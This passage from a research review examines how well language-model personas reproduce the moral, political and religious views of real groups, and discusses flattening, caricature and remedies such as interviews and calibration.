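Rating bribery or divorce in general is different from judging a particular case. The best-known collection of verdicts on cases comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants see a self-driving car that will kill somebody whatever it does, and choose whom it should spare. The cases differ in nine factors, including age, sex, social status, the number of lives, and whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians. Millions of people around the world took part.

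The experiment scores each preference from −1 to 1. For example, a score of 0.2 for youth means people spared the young 20 percentage points more often than the old. Zero means no preference, and a negative score means they spared the old more often.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge 10,000 cases of this kind. The models answered without a persona and then as 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as old and young, very religious and non-religious, or conservative and progressive. Each persona had a single trait, as in "You are a conservative person." To see how much a trait mattered, Kim and colleagues calculated

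difference = √ Σ (preference of one persona − preference of its opposite)²,

summed over the nine preferences, and did the same for the corresponding groups of real participants.

Among real people, choices differed most by age and gender, while conservatives and progressives chose similarly. Politics affected the models' choices far more than people's. The difference between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, equivalent to a shift of 48 percentage points in a single preference.

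Social status accounted for much of the shift. GPT-4o favoured high-status people when given a conservative persona and low-status people when given a progressive one. No group of real participants reversed the majority's preference on any of the nine factors.

The progressive persona also made GPT-4o a worse match for the people it was meant to represent. By the same formula, its distance from real progressives was 1.16, while the distance between GPT-4o without a persona and the participants as a whole was 0.85. Some other personas brought the model closer to their human counterparts, with distances of 0.71 for older people and 0.72 for people from Eastern countries.

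Under most personas, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became more likely to save men over women and pets over humans, so some of the changes had little to do with who the persona was. Researchers who compare a persona's answers only with the model's default answers could mistake this general effect for knowledge of a group.

### Liberals and conservatives

Models' own political leanings may cause errors when they simulate people with other views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared several models' answers with American opinion polls. They found that models trained on human feedback leaned left and poorly matched the views of people aged 65 and over. Telling a model which group to imitate did not remove the mismatch.

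Other early research drew on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed to explain moral disagreement. It distinguishes five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave models a liberal or conservative identity and found that their moral arguments changed to match. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) found that models reproduce the link between conservatism and respect for authority.

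GPT-4o's verdicts in the Moral Machine fit this theory better than the verdicts of real conservatives and progressives. Kim and colleagues link the conservative persona's preference for high-status people to respect for authority. The model seems to have applied a real difference in how the two camps think about morality to a dilemma where that difference hardly affects people's choices.

The prompt probably encouraged this, because it described the persona only as "conservative". A real conservative has other identities too, such as daughter, nurse or cyclist, and a fuller description might weaken the effect. The three models are also several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about how today's models simulate political groups.

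A model can mispredict how people vote when it is told their values but not their politics. Özkan simulated a past Turkish national election by giving a model each survey respondent's values but not their party preference. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but the simulated voters gave it 88.0%. Supporters of two ideologically distinct parties had such similar values in the survey that the model could not tell them apart. When the model estimated the national vote directly, it came close to the real result, but Özkan attributes this to memory, because the result was well known before the model's training ended.

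### What a religion teaches and what its members think

A community's official teaching can differ greatly from its members' opinions. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception, but most American Catholics don't consider it wrong. A simulated Catholic who condemns contraception reflects the Church's doctrine but misrepresents most American Catholics.

Zohny's Catholic bioethicist is a persona built on official Church teaching. It applies the principle of double effect, which can permit an act with a foreseen but unintended bad result, such as giving a dying patient pain relief that might shorten life. It also distinguishes ordinary treatment from extraordinary treatment, which a patient may refuse. Readers can check such a persona's verdicts against Church documents without surveying Catholics.

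*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) tested how well models apply religious teaching on a larger scale, using 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, including Roman Catholicism, Sunni Islam, Buddhism and, for comparison, secular philosophy. The models advised believers instead of playing them, but both tasks require working out what a tradition implies about a case. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was also one of the five models tested, scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise member of it would endorse), using guidance drawn from the tradition's texts. The user argued back after the first answer.

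When nobody mentioned the user's religion, the five models tested averaged −0.03 on the Catholic and Sunni dilemmas. Their default advice resembled secular counselling and tended to present religious obligations as optional. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) similarly found that models' default answers to everyday ethical questions generally leave religion out.

Telling the models in one sentence that the user was a practising believer raised the average to 0.40, so they can evidently draw on a good deal of doctrine that they don't use by default. A one-page guide to the tradition raised it to 0.71, but this is weaker evidence of the models' own knowledge because the guide supplied some of the teaching.

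Models that knew the user's faith still backed away from their answer in 17% of the conversations that had begun with a correct one. In one case, a Catholic had to decide about assisted dying for a father with cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained why the Church rejects it and suggested calling a priest. When the user said to set the faith aside for a moment, it switched to secular medical ethics, and its score fell from +1 to −1. A model simulating a Catholic in an ethics debate would face the same kind of request and would have to refuse it, although the lower score seems harsh for an adviser that did as the user asked.

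Some religions have no single teaching to simulate. A persona described only as "Protestant", for example, has no correct answer to questions on which denominations disagree. Kadous and colleagues first used a single guide to write all their Protestant dilemmas, and the models' scores ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran cases to 0.32 on Methodist ones. They then had a language model answer 50 everyday questions from the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions. The advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed in substance on 16%, mainly about the use of force, oaths, money, and rules for the body and the household. Models from the same family wrote and compared all the answers, so the real disagreement may be greater.

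There is less evidence on whether models can simulate what believers themselves think. In Tan and colleagues' study, the small open models predicted 49% of the most common answers among Chinese Protestants in Singapore, 47% among Chinese Catholics, and 44% among Chinese Buddhists, Malay Muslims and Indian Hindus. These differences are small, and some of the groups differ in ethnicity as well as religion. The questions ranged from crime to democracy, so the figures don't show how well the models would predict a Catholic's view of contraception.

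The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* contains answers from four models playing six Christians and six Muslims, chosen to show some of the diversity within each religion. Somebody would have to put the same questions to comparable believers to judge how faithful the answers are.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, compared simulated people with the individuals they represented, though on how strongly they held their beliefs and not on moral questions. In an earlier experiment, about 1,000 people had rated their confidence in one of their religious or scientific beliefs, then said how confident they would be if a trusted expert who shared the belief called the mechanism behind it unknown or a mystery. Guan had six models answer as the same people.

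The simulated believers started with confidence in their religious beliefs of between 5.1 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, close to the real believers' 5.4. When the expert called the mechanism a mystery, real believers' confidence fell by 0.61 points, while the simulated believers' average changed by between −0.25 and +0.09, depending on the model. Yet when the same models simulated the same people's scientific beliefs, confidence fell by at least a full point, roughly as it did among real people. The models had apparently learned a stereotype that overstates how comfortable religious believers are with mystery.

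## When do simulated communities become caricatures, and why?

Guan's simulated believers were too comfortable with mystery, and GPT-4o's simulated conservatives were too keen to save high-status people. In both cases the model stereotyped the group it was simulating. Stereotyping is one of three ways a simulation can misrepresent a community, and the three probably don't all have the same cause.

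### Flattening, caricature and the outsider's picture

Suppose half the people in a town are religious, and everyone rates euthanasia from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Believers average 4 and non-believers 6, but ratings vary widely within each group. The table compares the real town with three simulations, all of which get the overall average of 5 right.

| | Believers' average | Non-believers' average | Standard deviation within each group | Standard deviation in the whole town | Variation explained by religion |
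|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.2 | 10% |
| Flattening only | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.4 | 50% |
| Caricature only | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3.2 | 90% |

Flattening removes the disagreement within each group, while caricature pushes the groups further apart. The last simulation does both, but its overall average and standard deviation match the real town's, so a researcher who checked only those figures would miss both problems.

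The last column is a common measure of how strongly a label predicts people's answers:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + average variance within groups).

The figure rises from 10% to 50% when a simulation only makes the members of each group more alike, leaving believers and non-believers no further apart than before. A high figure therefore doesn't prove caricature unless the distance between the groups has also grown.

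A simulation can also give an outsider's picture of a group. Suppose the town's believers mostly oppose euthanasia because they fear that sick people would feel pressured to choose it, while their non-believing neighbours assume they are obeying scripture. If a model simulated believers who all quoted scripture, it could get every rating right and still describe believers as non-believers see them.

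### Members, outsiders and models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested directly whether models portray groups as outsiders imagine them. They chose 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including "Black woman", "Baby Boomer" and "person with impaired vision". For each identity, 100 members answered questions in their own words, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) also gave 100 answers each as a member. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Others asked for opinions on political topics such as immigration and gun control.

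Wang and colleagues removed explicit identity words from each answer and converted it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model answer, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider, then tested which was nearer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, some based on shared words and some on a five-point rating of what each answer expressed, because no single measure of text similarity is reliable.

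With six measures and four models, each question gives 24 comparisons per identity. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 comparisons for "White person", 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political topics (48 comparisons), they were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision were therefore the subject of such results in more than half the comparisons on both kinds of question. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

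The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the six measures use the same texts and tend to agree. Some of the human answers may also have come from chatbots. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers about life in America and judged that outsiders had used a language model for eight of the answers about women and six of those about non-binary people. Among members of those groups, the researcher found no such answers from women and two from non-binary people. Since some of the measures use only the nearest human answer, a few chatbot-written imitations could make a model look closer to outsiders than it is.

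The evidence of flattening is stronger. On nearly every measure, each model's 100 answers varied less than 100 members' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Their simulated non-binary people repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant used two sets of pronouns and called the matter complicated. The models also exaggerated differences between identities even more than the human outsiders did, so all three faults appeared in the same experiment.

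Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. Replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for White personas. The second remedy, raising the temperature setting, didn't restore human variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced as many unusual combinations of words as people did, but only because it had started writing nonsense. Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas may not need identity labels, since personas based on hobbies, personality types or star signs gave GPT-4 at least as much range as those based on race or gender.

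### Measuring caricature in a text

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to detect caricature without collecting human answers. It defines a caricature as a simulation that is both individuated, meaning that one can tell it apart from what an unspecified person would write, and exaggerated, meaning that it dwells too much on the persona's identity and too little on the topic.

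They had GPT-4 write 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. To measure individuation, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the persona's texts from texts by "a person", and recorded how often it was right. To measure exaggeration, they identified the words typical of the topic and the words typical of the persona, and drew a line between the two sets in the space of numerical meanings. If s is how far a group of texts leans towards the persona's end of that line, then

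exaggeration = [s(persona on topic) − s(anyone on topic)] / [s(persona on no topic) − s(anyone on topic)].

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it writes as if it had no assigned topic. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to post about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it wrote about identity and activism, but when the persona was just a "person", it wrote about computers.

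In simulated interviews, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for every persona. People from different groups often do think differently, so that isn't a fault in itself. Exaggeration was more revealing. It was highest in simulated forum posts for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. General topics such as health or relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones. Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic of health in five steps and found that exaggeration fell as they did so.

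A detailed dilemma may therefore produce less caricature than a general question about euthanasia. But the score only detects talk about identity, and a verdict can be a caricature without mentioning identity. GPT-4o's simulated conservatives exaggerated the importance of social status in quite specific cases, where they only chose whom a car should spare. The score can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, yet one of the stereotyped posts Cheng and colleagues quote is an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner.

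### Real differences and exaggerated ones

Some differences between simulated groups may be accurate, because real groups differ. Specialists in the philosophy of religion, for example, are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, and a simulation that hid this would be less faithful. Cheng and colleagues' method can't separate real differences from exaggerated ones, because it compares a model's outputs only with each other. If real non-binary people also talked about identity more than others do, the method would count some of this accurate difference as exaggeration.

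Data from people are needed to tell whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares four models with American and international surveys by measuring how much of the variation in answers is explained by a label, such as political views. Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figure is about 1.5% among people and as high as about 67% in the models. The models therefore greatly exaggerated a real political divide over gender roles, and at least one showed a large divide over banks where there is hardly any.

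Those are extreme cases. The median excess on the American questions was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and chance may account for much of that. With about 100 simulated people per question, a label with five categories would appear to explain about 4% of the variation even if it had no effect. Flattening also raises the share explained. A more telling result is that the highest and lowest groups were two to four times as far apart in the simulations as among real people.

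This exaggeration was hard to detect from the overall distributions of answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the probability of each answer, its estimates for the American survey differed from the real distribution by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still overstated how much people's labels determined their opinions.

The direction of a simulated difference is the best guide to whether a model is exaggerating a real difference or inventing one. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 simulate the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans. Among the real respondents, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the models widened this gap by 45 points. Women were also 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, but the models removed nearly all of that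 gap. Women liked hip-hop slightly more than men did, and the models reversed that difference.

These models seem to have followed the genres' reputations. If they had only amplified real differences, their simulated women would have been even fonder of country music. Anyone testing a moral simulation could look for similar cases where a group's opinions contradict its reputation, such as American Catholics' acceptance of contraception.

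The models' errors about which tastes go together were just as hard to see. The average strength of the link between liking one genre and liking another was 0.25 in the simulations and 0.26 among real people, but the simulations mostly linked the wrong genres. For instance, they linked hip-hop to bluegrass and reproduced little of the link between blues and classic rock. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the correlation between the simulated and real links was only 0.06.

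One should compare the simulation with human data on the distance between groups, the spread within them, and which group scores higher. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) applies a similar method to moral decisions, among other tasks, by testing whether the groups that disagree most in reality are also furthest apart in the simulation.

### Text written by outsiders

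Wang and colleagues attribute the outsider's picture to the models' training text. People seldom state their race or disability when they write about something else. A phrase such as "a blind person" is more likely to appear in text about blind people, much of it by sighted writers. A model told to answer as a blind person would therefore draw on what others have written about blindness. This could also explain the poor result for "White person", because White Americans rarely mention their own race and other people may mention it more often.

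The experiment with names supports this explanation. A name often identifies the author of a text, whereas a label usually identifies its subject, so names should lead a model towards what members of a group write themselves, and for Black personas they usually did. But a name is a weaker hint than a label, so the answers may have improved because they mentioned race less. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone trains two models on texts that differ in who wrote them.

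*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) suggests a rival explanation, which is that the training text may contain survey answers that people gave because they were socially acceptable. A model that learned from such answers would misrepresent a group even if every answer came from the group's own members.

### Rewarding the likeliest answer

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) hypothesise that models flatten groups because training rewards them for guessing right. This explanation, which they call the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis, doesn't depend on biased text.

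Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and a model expresses that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen member is

U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁,

where p₁ is the share holding the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by giving the most common opinion every time. If a group is divided 60 to 40, a model that reproduces the division matches a random member 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always sides with the majority matches 60%. A model rewarded for matches should therefore hide the minority even if it knows exactly how large the minority is.

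The proof is correct, but pre-training doesn't reward a model in this way. It penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. The average penalty is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. A model that was certain of the majority opinion would incur an unlimited penalty the first time it met a dissenter. Pre-training should therefore teach a model the 60 to 40 division. Wang and colleagues blame this same penalty for flattening, and the objection applies to them too. The hypothesis fits post-training better, because developers often reward complete answers at that stage.

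Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models on American survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on a single answer for 80% of the personas. Only 40% of the corresponding groups of real people were as united. On immigration, the figures were nearly 100% and 30%. The true difference is probably larger, because the survey averaged only about 16 respondents per group, and small groups are more likely to be unanimous by chance.

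These results show severe flattening but not its cause, because Li and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of training. Optimizing for accuracy can't explain all of GPT-4's errors either. When the persona included sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a personal choice, as half the real respondents did. When the persona also included religion, GPT-4's most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. That looks like a caricature of religious people in addition to the flattening.

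### Post-training

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of small open models to test whether post-training reduces variety. One model in each pair had extra training on preferences, meaning judgements by humans or other models about which of two answers is better.

In one task, simulated people chose a colour for each of 199 words, and did so twice. The repetition matters because answers can vary for two reasons. People may have different ideas of a word, or they may all be equally unsure about it. If they have different ideas, two people's choices will differ more than one person's two choices do. Murthy and colleagues measured this as

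diversity = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2.

Real people scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5 on average. In another task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For real people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. In the simulations, preference training lowered it by about eight percentage points, and only a few models without that training reached the human level.

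This is the only proposed cause that has been tested by comparing models with different training, but the result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity", suggests. Nearly all the models without preference training had already been trained to follow instructions, which is also post-training. The one that hadn't, the original Llama 2, gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out. The study therefore shows that preference training usually reduces variety in small models on tasks unrelated to ethics. It doesn't show how much variety the earlier stages of post-training remove.

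Other results suggest that the post-training stages matter too. The simulations made with GPT-3, which predates today's post-training, kept 99% of the human spread, and in Ziaei's study a Llama model before post-training lost no more variety outside the West than within it. But training a model to be inoffensive can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also flattened groups, even though its developers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

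### Low temperature

A temperature of 0 removes the variation within a group whose members all receive the same prompt. It can also exaggerate the differences between groups, as it may have done with Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers.

But flattening also occurs without low temperature. Wang and colleagues found it at a temperature of 1, and Li and colleagues found it in GPT-4's probabilities, which they read directly instead of sampling answers. Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2 and found that this increased variety less than changing the prompt did. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question added more variety than a persona did, so more variety does not necessarily mean a more faithful simulation.

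### A bare label

If a prompt gives only a label, the model has nothing else to base its answer on. Wang and colleagues gave a model the same one-line description 100 times and compared its answers with those of 100 people who had lived different lives, so the model's answers were almost bound to vary less.

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of detail. Four open models answered six World Values Survey questions as people from six countries, and a personality test as people from three, with 300 simulated people per country. Chae and colleagues measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, as a percentage of the same distance in human answers.

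| Persona | Differences between countries, as a share of the human level |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% |
| One-line description expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% |
| Detailed profile of traits, beliefs and lifestyle | 14% to 59% |

The label alone exaggerated national differences, while the detailed profiles nearly erased some of them. Chae and colleagues call this near-erasure "flattening", although it concerns differences between countries rather than disagreement within them.

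Neither result isolates the effect of detail. The detailed profiles had traits drawn at random without regard to country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar beliefs and lifestyles. With the bare label, each country's answers probably bunched together, and the measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which doesn't account for how close two answers are on a scale. Some of the apparent caricature may therefore be reduced variation within countries.

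The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. Measured by the same divergence, the detailed profiles matched the human answers best in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, even though they preserved the least difference between countries in all eight. On the values questions, giving every country the same average answers would have produced only 9% of the models' typical error.

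Adding more detail doesn't reliably prevent caricature, especially when a model invents the detail. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier research on election forecasts and opinion surveys in which simulated populations moved further from real outcomes as a model invented more of their attributes.

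## Can better prompts, personal data or further training make simulations faithful?

Inventing details about simulated people doesn't reliably help. Researchers have tried better remedies, ranging from rewording the prompt, which needs no human data, to training a model on thousands of human answers. These remedies are all hard to judge because results also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the remedy.

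### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Anyone making a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, which details to include in each persona, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Several options are usually defensible, so a researcher who tries a few can report whichever worked best. This freedom is known as analytic flexibility, and Cummins (2025) measured its effect in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

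Cummins used nine models, under 252 combinations of settings, to simulate 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The two attitudes correlated at 0.26 among the real people, and at −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest result, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, but at 1.5 the same model gave −0.18. With only 85 people, chance would probably account for about half of the range. Settings that did well on one test, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another.

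Cummins also reran an experiment from "Out of One, Many" in which GPT-3 predicted each respondent's missing answer from their other answers. In the original study, the pattern of links between GPT-3's answers to different questions correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Across the 53 combinations of settings that gave usable results in the rerun, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried only one combination could therefore have honestly reported either a success or a failure.

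One safeguard is to choose the settings using one group of people and test them on another, but the groups must be large enough. With 500 respondents split in half, the best settings scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. With the 85 people, the best settings produced a correlation that differed from the human one by 0.003 in one half and by 0.38 in the other.

For moral questions in particular, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much personas change a model's answers and how stable those answers are, in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. Fifteen models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers the five concerns of moral foundations theory, as 100 different personas. Each persona rated all 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times over. The study defines

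robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to a question),

susceptibility = average standard deviation between personas' mean answers to a question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, meaning that a persona's repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 points. DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 had a robustness of about 3.3, so their answers typically varied by about 0.3 points. Susceptibility differed much less between models, ranging from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, because models from the same company had similar scores whatever their size. But companies also pre-train their models differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training.

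Neither susceptibility nor robustness measures faithfulness. The personas don't correspond to people who took the questionnaire, so a model could score high on susceptibility while changing its answers in the wrong direction, or high on robustness while being consistently wrong. Near-perfect stability isn't realistic either, since people changed about half their ratings of sacrificial dilemmas within a week.

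### Asking for the whole distribution

The simplest remedy, called verbalised sampling, is to prompt a model to estimate how a population would divide on a question, instead of having it simulate the members one by one. This relies on the finding that models can give probabilities that their own repeated answers don't match.

Özkan tried it with three models on World Values Survey questions in Turkey, scoring each result as

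fidelity = 100 × (1 − share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution).

The scores were 7 to 10 points higher than with personas. But the stated distributions varied too much, with 126% to 137% of the human standard deviation, whereas the personas' answers had varied too little. Narrowing the distributions without moving their averages reduced the spread to 111% and raised fidelity by about two points. Deciding how far to narrow them presumably requires knowing something about how much people disagree, so this correction may not be possible without human data.

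Two other easy fixes failed in the same study. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the spread at about half the human level. Having a model write a backstory for each persona lowered fidelity by 10 or 11 points and reduced the spread to between 20% and 37% of the human level.

A model can estimate the distribution of answers in a population that nobody has surveyed, but nobody can check the estimate. Where a survey does exist, the model may just be reproducing results from its training data. Özkan looked for signs of reasoning by changing a relevant fact in the prompt, which moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. An irrelevant change moved it by 1.49 points, so the first shift isn't evidence of reasoning. The model's estimates for subgroups were also no more accurate than its estimate for the whole country.

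Verbalised sampling doesn't show which answers tend to occur together in the same person, either. Drawing each simulated person's answers independently from the stated distributions would recreate the jumbled respondents in Kumagae and Kaneko's test.

### Earlier answers and long interviews

Predicting individuals requires information about them, but even a little helps. When Özkan described Turkish respondents to two models by five of their values, the models predicted ten of the respondents' other attitudes about three points better than from demographic details alone.

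Park and colleagues collected far more data. An AI interviewed each of their 1,052 American participants for about two hours on their life stories and views on society, and the participants also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered 150 General Social Survey questions as each person, without seeing that person's answer to that question. The researchers had already removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

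| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from the study's first version, in 2024. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this figure is the simulation's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers the simulation got right. The equivalent figure for interviews in the current version is 87%. Guessing the most common answer already scores 75%, so interviews close half the gap between that score and the limit set by people's own consistency. Interviews and surveys together close two-thirds of it.

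That is a substantial improvement, and including both interviews and surveys in the prompt also reduces other faults. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure, and the average correlation between questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the human 0.12. Simulations based on demographic details agreed more with the model's generic answers (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). Those based on interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic answers (64%). The gap in accuracy between political groups also shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in people's own consistency.

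The extra information didn't help predict how people shared or risked real money in five economic games. The simulated choices were no closer to a participant's own choices than the average choice was, and they were still too close to the choices that earned the most money. An interview may therefore convey a person's stated moral views without showing how they behave when fairness costs them money.

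Collecting all this is expensive, at $60 per participant for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But a much shorter interview may be nearly as useful, since deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

### Why a larger study found so little

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a simulation of one person based on extensive data about them. The researchers ran 19 new studies with members of a panel who had already answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

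The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for simulations based on demographic details and 0.08 for a model told nothing about the person. The study also measured

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale).

The twins scored 0.748, which was not significantly better than the 0.746 for a model given demographic details. A model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

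Some of the contrast with the 85% comes from how the researchers calculated their scores. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations because they correlated answers across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Suppose Ana rates theft, the death penalty and divorce 1, 4 and 7 for how justifiable they are, and Ben rates them 1, 6 and 8. A simulation that gives both of them the average ratings, 1, 5 and 7.5, has a correlation of 0.99 with each person's answers. It reflects that people condemn theft more than divorce, but not that Ben is more permissive than Ana. The correlations in the mega-study measure only how well simulations capture such differences between people.

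The calculation can't be the whole explanation, though. Given the interviews, Claude matched ten percentage points more answers than guessing the most common answer did, so it must have learned something about the individuals. A more important difference is probably how much the personal data reveal about the questions asked. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews covered at length. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

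In the mega-study, the personal data were much less informative. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model on the same data, plus up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and the correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. No method could have predicted the answers very well from these data. The choice of language model mattered less. The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

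So an interview about someone's faith and family might help a model predict their view of divorce but not how they would allocate ventilators. Answers to moral questions could be especially hard to predict when people want to look good. In the mega-study, correlations were lower for outcomes where one answer was more socially acceptable, though they were higher for outcomes about helping others.

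### When a simple statistical model is enough

A statistical model can match these simulations if it has other people's answers to the same question. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort people by their demographic details and other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6% of answers, practically the same as Claude did with the interview and survey answers. In the mega-study, the twins' correlations matched those of a statistical model trained on about 180 people, and their accuracy matched that of one trained on about 75.

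So a researcher who can ask a few hundred people a question has little reason to use digital twins, at least for questions like those in the mega-study. The language model is more useful when nobody has answered the question yet, because the statistical model can't make predictions without answers. But the language model still needs background information about the individuals to do better than guesses based on demographics.

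Estimating a community's average takes even less human data. The twins' averages typically differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of about ten randomly chosen people would be roughly as accurate.

### Calibration and transfer

If researchers know how often real people give each answer to a question, they can calibrate the simulated answers to match. Calibration corrects the average and spread of the answers to each question it covers, but it can't show which people hold which opinions. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test, calibrated respondents still covered the population less well than respondents generated by a simple statistical model.

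Ku and colleagues combined calibration with transfer from one set of questions to another. They gave three models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 questions and asked the models to predict the same voters' answers to 14 others. The prompt also stated how the whole population had answered those 14, to show which views were common.

The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for guessing the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on about 960 voters. Ku and colleagues say the model reached roughly 90% of the statistical ceiling but, as with the 85% figure, most of that comes from knowing the most common answers. With the 28 earlier answers, the model closed slightly less than half the gap between guessing the most common answer and the random forest.

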